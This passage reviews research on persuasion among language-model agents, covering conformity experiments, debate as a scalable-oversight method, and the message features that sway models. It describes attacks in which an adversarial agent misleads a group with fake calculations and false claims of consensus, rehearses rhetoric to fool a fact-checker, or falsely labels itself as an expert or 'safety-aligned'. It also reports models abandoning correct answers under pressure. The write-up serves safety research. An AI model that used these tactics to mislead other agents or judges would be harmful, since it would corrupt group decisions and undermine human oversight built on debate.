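A lone voice should have its best chance of moving a group when most members secretly agree with it. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject a norm but publicly go along with it, each believing that the others support it. Among people, such a norm can collapse quickly once someone objects openly.

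YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, reproduced this situation in 100 scenarios, such as a staff meeting about a policy requiring five days a week in the office. In each scenario, 16 of the 20 agents privately opposed the policy and 4 supported it. After two rounds of discussion, 64–94% of the private opponents, depending on the model, made neutral or supportive public statements. The program then inserted a message from an open dissenter, who mentioned serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. The agents then held two more rounds of discussion.

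YS counted a cascade when the share of agents in open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. For seven of the eight models, cascades occurred in 0% to 26% of scenarios, including 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Kimi-K2.7. Four-fifths of the group already shared the dissenter's opinion, but the dissenter's message usually didn't lead them to express it.

The prompts made that failure more likely by telling the private opponents that others seemed to support the policy and giving them the goal of fitting in. When YS removed both instructions, conformity fell in seven models and rose in one, but it still ranged from 52% to 92%, so the instructions don't fully explain it. YS reports only conformity for this version, so it's unclear whether an open dissenter would have had more success. The scoring was also crude, because a program looked for words such as "concerns" or "reasonable"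 and counted any statement with no such word as conforming.

GPT-4o was the exception, with cascades in 48% of scenarios, even though Ersoz found it rigid and attributed that rigidity to its training. Llama 3.3 70B, a relative of the model he found flexible, had cascades in only 9%. How readily a model changes sides seems to depend heavily on the situation, which makes it less plausible that a single cause in its training explains the behavior.

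The content of the message also mattered. When the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who shared its concerns, cascades rose from 48% to 64% of scenarios with GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% with Llama 3.3 70B. Claiming that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition worked less well, producing cascades in 25% of scenarios with GPT-4o and 36% with Llama. Neither claim helped with GPT-4o-mini, and Kimi-K2.7 never produced a cascade. The claims of support were consistent with the agents' private beliefs, but the listeners could not check them, so an adversary could make the same claims falsely.

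### Replaying human discussions

The jurors in Ersoz's experiment rarely agreed, but other groups of models agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used 100 recorded discussions in which small groups of people worked on the Wason card selection task. Participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." The correct choice is to turn over the cards showing vowels and odd numbers, and most people get it wrong at first.

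Shao replaced every participant with an agent that started from the answer that person gave before the discussion. He ran the agents on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a chat mode and a mode that reasons at length. In the 45 human groups where everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended with all members giving the same answer. The matching groups of agents reached full agreement in 85.2% of cases in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The gap would look larger if all 100 human groups were counted, since only 24.0% of them ended in full agreement by the strictest count. But that figure is low partly because some people never spoke.

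Agents can agree without having persuaded one another. Shao ran the groups again without letting agents read their peers' messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so discussion produced most of it. Discussion also spread errors. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% without messages to 32% with them. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without messages, all on the correct answer. These agents had mostly dropped the answers they were given and solved a familiar puzzle for themselves.

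When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. He didn't test this version without messages, so the error could have come from discussion or from every copy of the model making the same mistake independently.

The pattern reversed on a question of opinion. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students had. This result is only suggestive because it comes from five groups, but it is consistent with the hung juries. Perhaps agents readily give up an assigned position only when they can work out a better answer.

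### Why one persuader can still succeed

Different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the attacks in which one adversary misled a whole group. The attacks used exam questions, and an agent with no stake in its first answer can abandon it after reading a plausible calculation. Ersoz's jurors each had a character to play and, in most runs, an assigned verdict to defend.

Instructions of this kind measurably change the results. A single sentence about keeping an open mind tripled the number of vote changes among the Llama-4-Scout jurors. In Shao's chat groups, telling the agents to stay true to their roles lowered full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%. Ju and colleagues instead made one of their three listeners extremely suggestible. A designer can therefore make a group seem stubborn or gullible through prompts alone, and neither result is strong evidence of how the same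 models would behave with ordinary instructions.

The persuaders differed even more. Juror 8 and the dissenters studied by Baltaji and colleagues were ordinary models with a minority opinion. The closest equivalent among the attacks is Ju and colleagues' untrained insider, which did far less damage than the trained one. The evidence that a lone voice is weak comes from untrained agents, so it can't be extended to an agent that has practised on its listeners. An adversary also has instructions never to give in, whereas about half of Baltaji and colleagues' lone dissenters changed their opinions.

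Group size and the voting rule matter too. Suppose that a persuader convinces each listener with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. In a group of three, it needs one of its two listeners to win a majority:

> 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

In a group of twelve, it needs at least six of its eleven listeners, and the probability falls to about 1.2%. For a unanimous verdict it needs all eleven:

> 0.2¹¹ ≈ 1 in 49 million

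The same skill at persuasion can therefore look like a serious threat in one experiment and have no visible effect in another. Each listener who is won over can help persuade the rest, so the odds of swaying a large group may be better than if listeners were independent. Even so, the persuader's target in the jury experiment was far harder than in most of the attacks. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run in the baseline, which is negligible in a jury of twelve but could decide the outcome in a group of three.

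## The case that honest argument has the advantage

A persuader's success also depends on whether anyone argues back. Judged debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, an adversary that faces a capable opponent should usually lose, and making both debaters more skilful should help the judge find the truth.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

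A false answer usually conflicts with many facts, and the dishonest debater defending it needs an explanation for each. The honest debater only has to find one conflict that the judge can check. The dishonest debater can also attack the true answer, but the honest debater can reply truthfully.

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from some position in chess. To confirm this without help, a judge would have to examine every reply Black could make, every answer to each reply, and so on. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply it considers best, the first debater answers, and the judge only has to look at where that one line of play ends. In general, a judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle the questions in a class called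 NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger. But a real opponent may overlook the winning reply.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so all the evidence the judge saw was genuine.

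Ordinary language gives a liar more freedom. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda published later in 2018, raises two doubts about the proposal: whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### One speaker or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on language models of the GPT-4 generation. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, then spent three rounds defending different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

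For comparison, the researchers used a one-sided procedure called consultancy. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the consultant. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from the two options.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
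| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The 54% accuracy is an average over honest and dishonest consultants, so it doesn't show how badly the dishonest ones misled the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement and 54% accuracy, it must have accepted about 94% of the correct consultants and 86% of the wrong ones.

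Khan and colleagues also examined what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They used Best-of-N, the same selection technique that others have used to strengthen adversaries, and ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models. Each version received an Elo rating, as chess players do, for the debates in which it defended the right answer, and another for those in which it defended the wrong one. The ratings predict who wins:

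> chance that the honest debater wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((liar's rating − honest debater's rating) ÷ 400))

Models had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this lead was larger for more persuasive models. A lead of 100 points gives the honest debater a 64% chance of winning, compared with 50% when ratings are equal. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. They became less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

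The honest side's advantage in these results came largely from the verified quotations, which the judge could trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, the model judge became less accurate, because a liar could describe a story that didn't exist. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, the judge was more accurate than with both, so free argument helped the liar in this setting.

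Extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy either. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's dropped after the second round. Some of the honest advantage may also have come from the models' training, which had encouraged honesty. The models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers chose plausible wrong answers and adjusted the prompts to reduce this. An adversary trained to deceive might not concede.

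### What the opponent contributes

Arnesen and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B by having copies of it debate similar story questions for two turns each, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts to make it less agreeable. After this self-play, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for being right. Consultants trained in the same way became more convincing without making the judge more accurate.

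To find out why debate works better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two procedures that fall between them:

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who read each other's speeches | 77% |

Judges' verdicts were nine points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Seven of those points come from seeing a case for each answer, and at most two come from letting the debaters reply to each other. Debates with only one turn, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from debates with replies.

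One transcript suggests a reason. The question was why a family in a story was travelling, and each debater said the other had misinterpreted a character's words. A judge who hasn't read the story learns little from two nearly identical objections. So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original. Judges do better when someone argues for the other answer, but in these experiments the refutation itself contributed little.

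The opponent may matter more during training. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the stories than it had before self-play, whereas the trained consultant seemed to quote less and repeated itself more. The debaters' success with the judge also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, while the consultants' success did so much less. Perhaps the debaters learned to give better evidence, while the consultants learned tricks that worked on one judge.

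### Judges of recent models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argues alone. The table shows how much the critic improved a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

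| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance, and the third gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it told right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. As in the work by Arnesen and colleagues, removing the rebuttals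 made no measurable difference. These proposers were mistaken rather than deceptive, so the results are weaker evidence about detecting deliberate deception than about catching errors.

People also seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side.

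*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges chose between two options, so 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Some of the gain may also be luck, since the debate group began well below 50%. The result is far weaker than the 88% that Khan and colleagues report, perhaps because these judges had no verified quotations.

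Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of models acting as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma-3-4B is a small model, so hearing both sides can make a weak judge less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance.

### When a falsehood goes unanswered

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, removed the reply altogether. One agent explained the correct answer to a question about common misconceptions, another defended a false one, and a judge chose between them after a single statement from each. All three agents ran on the same model. The basic measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer:

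> persuasion override rate = wrong verdicts ÷ all verdicts

A judge that is confidently wrong is more dangerous than one that is unsure, so Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

> confidence-weighted rate = total confidence of the wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence of all verdicts

Confidence here is the judge's own rating, from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge is wrong on 3 of 10 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on each of those and 0.6 on each of the other seven. Its error rate is 30%, but its error rate weighted by confidence is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or about 39%.

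They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varied the maximum length of the statements from 30 to 300 words. All the models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. The weighted rate of these errors was lowest when the limit was about 90 to 120 words. Most models did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky. The largest, Phi-4, often remained confident when it was wrong.

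However, the truthful agent had to be neutral and concise, while its opponent had to be forceful and emotional and admit no doubt. An honest agent that was free to argue might have done better. The rate also includes mistakes the judge would have made even if both statements had been neutral.

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to prepare a falsehood for a fact-checker. Two agents argue for and against a claim in four stages, each choosing whether to appeal to logic, emotion or authority. They gradually favour whichever appeal does better against the opponent. The false side's final statement then goes to the fact-checker, a separate model that decides whether the claim is true.

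When Qwen3-32B played every role, a fact-checker with no special defence gave the attacker's verdict in 98.8% of trials. Most of the defences that Huang and colleagues tried did little to prevent this. In a sample of trials, the fact-checker would have given that verdict about 23.5% of the time without reading anything, but excluding those cases hardly changes the attacker's success rate.

Adapting the rhetoric explains little of this success. In a separate comparison, agents that adapted their appeals succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 95.6% for agents that picked among the three appeals at random. A more likely explanation is that the fact-checker saw only one side, because the opponent that had argued for the truth in rehearsal was absent when the decision was made. A model that has to judge a claim by the evidence supplied may also take that evidence at face value. The attack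 is therefore closer to an extreme form of consultancy than to a debate in which the honest side lost.

### Debaters who don't believe their own case

Even in this attack, some of the statements that Qwen3-32B wrote for the false side argued for the truth instead, so Huang and colleagues had to check each one before using it. Eleven of the 1,600 trials failed because the model declined to assert an obvious falsehood about health.

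If models argue badly for things they don't believe, honest agents have a further advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, including in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against those answers in front of another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when defending their original answers.

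Another judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's belief. It rated the arguments against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate text. Lying often has this effect in people, but they don't know whether the comparison applies to models.

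The judge's own opinions may also explain the debaters' success. It chose the same side of a question in roughly 78–86% of its verdicts, depending on the procedure, whichever model was arguing. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often when arguing for what they believed, even with worse arguments. An advantage for sincere arguments also wouldn't protect a group from an agent that sincerely believes a wrong answer. The study suggests that sincerity may help, but it can't show that correct answers tend to win because its questions had no correct answers.

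When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second in each round won significantly more often than chance in nearly every pairing. A persuader in a group might gain a similar advantage by speaking last.

### From a judge to a group of peers

Together, these experiments suggest that honest argument has an advantage when someone presents the opposing case, the judge can check the evidence, and the judge is competent enough to do so. A group of agents may not meet any of these conditions.

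Judged debate guarantees an opponent, but in a group, one exists only if some honest agent starts with a different answer and defends it. An agent that asks one specialist for an answer and acts on it hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about people by noting that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. For such a listener, the relevant result from Khan and colleagues is that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

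An opponent in a group can also change sides, whereas a debater in front of a judge keeps its assigned answer to the end. And a checkable claim only helps if someone checks it, which nobody did in Ju and colleagues' debate about a differential equation.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes. In a group of identical models, an honest agent that objects is no better at this than its listeners, so they may have little reason to trust its objection over the adversary's claim. But in the GPT-4o groups that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, agreement with the adversary fell during the debate, as one would expect if the truth had an advantage.

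Carro and colleagues' 2026 study comes closest to testing how moving from a single judge to a group affects verdicts. Panels of three model judges read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. All three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but some judges' prompts contained a true belief about the subject and the others' contained a false one. Reading the debate strengthened both beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the false one. Discussion then narrowed the gap, to 84.7% and 15.3%, largely because judges in the minority gave in to the majority.

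Among copies of one model, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or that the false beliefs in the prompts may have influenced the judges more strongly. The gap could also be due to chance, but there is no sign in these results that truth has an advantage. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and those with the false belief adopted it 27.8% of the time.

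## What makes an argument persuasive to a language model

The trained insider's claim that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12 combined a supposed calculation, complete confidence and a false report of consensus. The transcript doesn't show which of these persuaded the honest agent that switched. To find out, researchers have to change one feature of a message and keep the rest the same. Most such experiments use a single listener, so no other agent's replies can affect the result.

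### Reasons and bare assertions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured how much giving reasons helps a persuader. Their test, DuET-PD, asks a model a multiple-choice question and then sends it three messages. These push a plausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer otherwise. Every message begins by asserting that another option is correct. The simplest version contains only this assertion, while six others add an appeal, such as evidence, an expert's endorsement or an attempt to arouse fear. After each message, the test repeats the original question.

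The questions came from MMLU-Pro and SALAD-Bench, a safety test in which one option is the safe response. The table shows the share of answers that had changed after three messages, averaged over both tests.

| What followed the assertion | Two GPT-4o models: right answers abandoned | Two GPT-4o models: wrong answers corrected | Seven small open models: right answers abandoned | Seven small open models: wrong answers corrected |
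|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Evidence | 40.9% | 85.8% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Logical argument | 40.3% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 83.7% |
| An institution's endorsement | 40.2% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| An expert's endorsement | 38.3% | 82.0% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Negative emotion | 34.7% | 80.9% | 65.9% | 81.2% |
| Positive emotion | 34.1% | 79.6% | 65.8% | 79.5% |

Most of the persuasive effect comes from the assertion alone. Evidence and logic made the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, somewhat easier to persuade, but they didn't help persuade the small open models, and emotional appeals were less persuasive than the assertion alone.

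Evidence also helped false answers about as much as true ones. It raised the share of right answers the models abandoned by 8.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers they corrected by 7.7. Overall, the models accepted corrections much more often than falsehoods, but that doesn't prove they could tell the two apart, because the corrections concerned questions they had just got wrong and were probably already less sure about.

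On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three misleading messages. The 27.3% is a share of all the questions, so GPT-4o kept about half of its right answers, not a quarter as Tan and colleagues imply in their discussion. GPT-4o-mini lost 71.3% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 96.7%. The first message usually caused most of the loss.

GPT-4o was much firmer on the safety questions, where it abandoned only 12.5% of its right answers, but it also accepted only 26.3% of the corrections offered by others. Five of the seven open models, by contrast, gave up safe answers more readily than unsafe ones on these questions. In all three families where the researchers could compare an older and a newer version, the newer one abandoned more right answers on both tests. They suspect that training that rewards agreeable replies is the cause, but they didn't test this.

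### Psychological strategies

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of techniques. Their persuader had to convince a listener of a false fact, for example that the German writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. The persuader either chose its own approach or followed one of eleven strategies from psychology. The fluency strategy is named after people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to process, and the scarcity strategy after their tendency to value what seems rare.

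The same model played both persuader and listener. The table below shows how often the listener adopted the false fact when the persuader used no strategy and when it used each of seven of the eleven strategies. The GPT-4o column is approximate because it combines separate results for four subject areas.

| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 19% |
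| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% | 30% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% | 23% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% | 23% |
| Appeal to authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 20% |
| Many arguments | 24.1% | 47.5% | 70.4% | 17% |
| Appeal to conformity | 20.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% | 7% |

Fluency raised the success rate by at least eight points with every model, and flattery lowered it with every model. The effects of the other strategies varied by model. Repetition worked best with Qwen but was slightly worse than no strategy with Llama. Effects also varied by subject. With Falcon, fluency was nearly ten points better than any other strategy on geography, but it was not the best strategy in any of the other three subjects.

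Each model was persuading itself, so the columns don't show which model is easiest to persuade. Falcon may be easy to persuade, good at persuading, or both. Some strategies may also have affected the persuader rather than the listener. Ju and colleagues think that Llama's safety training held it back when it had to argue for falsehoods, and an instruction to use a particular technique might simply have made it argue more forcefully.

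When the models weren't told which strategy to use, they chose poorly. GPT-4o classified 71% of Llama's messages as relying on the quality of their arguments, although instructing Llama to use that strategy improved its success rate by less than three points. Qwen most often chose flattery, its least effective strategy. The researchers then trained the three open models on 3,000 facts to prefer messages that had worked. Without instructions to use a strategy, Llama's success rate rose only to 30.2% and Falcon's to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell to 40.8%. The gains were far smaller than the trained insider achieved by practising against models of its listeners, so learning which technique to use may not help much on its own.

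### Tone, length and format

These strategies change what a message claims as well as how it sounds. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) came closer to changing only the tone in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, where they had GPT-4o reword the same persuasive messages politely. They sent four misleading messages about each of 1,236 yes-or-no questions, which covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hate speech. In other conditions, they added statistics to the messages, presented the persuader as a supervisor or told the listener that it had low self-esteem.

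The figures below are the share of questions on which the misleading messages didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over the three subjects. A higher number means a more resistant listener.

| Listener | Original messages | Polite wording | Added statistics | From a supervisor | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 68.8% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% | 55.9% | 50.8% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
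| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% | 41.8% | 37.9% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 16.2% | 17.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Politeness made four of the six models harder to persuade and barely affected the other two. This would make sense if blunt assertion accounts for most of the persuasion, as it did in DuET-PD, because politeness softens the assertion. But adding statistics had a similar effect on the two weakest listeners, so rewriting the messages in any style may have weakened them. A reviewer who checked a sample also found statistics that contradicted one another.

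Mistral was more resistant in every altered condition, which suggests that the original wording happened to be unusually effective against it. Combining techniques had equally inconsistent effects. On the general-knowledge questions, switching from the most effective single technique to a combination lowered the share of attacks GPT-4o-mini resisted from 64.5% to 49.4%, but raised Mistral's from 11.1% to 48.1%.

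Some of the evidence on confidence, length and format comes from messages that people wrote. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

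Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies with bullet points or numbered lists were slightly more persuasive to models, and the estimate for people was about the same but less certain. Definitive words such as "certainly" helped a little with people but had no detectable effect on models. These results don't separate style from content, since a long reply may also contain better arguments. Agarwal and Khanna varied the length limit on statements directly, but they changed it for the honest side as well.

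People also responded better to replies that brought in material far from the original post, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave earlier models conflicting web pages on disputed questions and reported something similar. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

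### The claimed source

Newer models do respond to credibility when the prompt states it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and added one sentence about how others had answered, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The sentence gave no reasons for the answer. It varied only in whether the answer came from experts, friends or other language models, and in how many of them there were. The reported answer was right half the time, so it carried no information about which answer was correct.

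This is how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine respondents had supposedly agreed on it:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends influenced the models about as much as nine other models did. On reading comprehension, the models got 10–12% of questions wrong without seeing anyone else's answer. Nine other models raised that error rate by only a few percentage points, while nine experts more than tripled it.

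Bajaj and Tiganj also set one person against one model. The listeners changed their original answer in only 4–13% of cases. When they did, they sided with a human expert 81–95% of the time, depending on the type of question, but with a friend only 28–40% of the time. So the listeners deferred to people because of their claimed expertise, not just because they were human.

The experiment by Soffer and colleagues supports this. The conformity rate was 13.3% when the mistaken peers had no label, 11.8% when they were called "human participants", and 17.4% when they were called AI assistants like the listener. The difference between human and unlabelled peers could be due to chance, and the models may have treated unlabelled participants in a study as human anyway.

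Arbitrary group labels had a larger effect. A model in "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when its peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% when they were in Group Green. When models reasoned before answering, the gap narrowed, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%. People showed the same pattern more strongly in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues cite. Participants conformed in 58% of cases with their own group and 8% with another.

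Describing the peers as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Like the expert label, this description was just text in a prompt, and an adversary could describe itself the same way.

A claim of authority may matter less when an argument comes with it, because a listener given only an answer has little besides its source to judge it by. In DuET-PD, an expert's endorsement persuaded the two OpenAI models slightly less well than evidence did, and the supervisor label made Mistral much harder to persuade. A supervisor is also not necessarily an expert, so these results don't really conflict.

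### The number of apparent supporters

Bajaj and Tiganj varied the number of respondents from one to nine while keeping the source the same. Conformity increased with the number of respondents, but how they were labeled had a larger effect. If the regression uses natural logarithms, it suggests that going from one model to nine raises the odds of agreement by about 40%, while labeling the respondents as experts instead of models nearly triples them.

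More persuaders don't necessarily help once they have to argue. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, had one agent debate one or more opponents for four rounds. Each agent's prompt contained a "belief box", a list of statements with a strength from 1 to 5. The target started with a position that was correct or, on ethics cases, the one that had won an earlier argument. All its opponents defended the same alternative. The target gave up its position at these rates:

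| Target | Exam: 1 opponent | Exam: 3 opponents | Ethics: 1 opponent | Ethics: 2 opponents | Ethics: 3 opponents | Ethics: 4 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The figures in Bilgin and colleagues' paper mostly go against its conclusion that larger groups have more influence. Only Phi-4 gave way clearly more often to four opponents than to one, and only on the ethics cases. On exam questions, all three models gave way more often to a single opponent. This may be because several agents inventing arguments for the same wrong answer are more likely to contradict one another, but the researchers didn't check.

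Telling a listener that others agree can also backfire. In the 2025 strategy experiment, appealing to conformity cut GPT-4o's success at persuading itself from about 19% to 11%. Yet a similar claim worked on the GPT-4o agents in YS's office scenarios, perhaps because they already privately agreed with the dissenter.

### Individual models and individual people

If models responded to arguments as people do, a century of research on persuasion would be a good guide to their weaknesses. The ChangeMyView comparison suggests that it is a poor one. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between each model's verdicts and the posters' with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

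> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Half of the replies had changed the poster's view, so guessing would give 50% agreement. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 had the highest agreement, at 58.9% (a kappa of 0.178), and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, with a kappa of 0.079. The models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people.

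Some models were too easy to persuade and others too hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite erred mostly by accepting replies that had not persuaded the real poster, while GLM-4.7 erred mostly by rejecting replies that had. A group of different models might therefore include both kinds.

The models seemed to give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion had persuaded 41.7% of posters but persuaded the models 24.3% of the time. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility (such as personal experience or professional expertise) had persuaded 57.1% of posters and persuaded the models 65.9% of the time.

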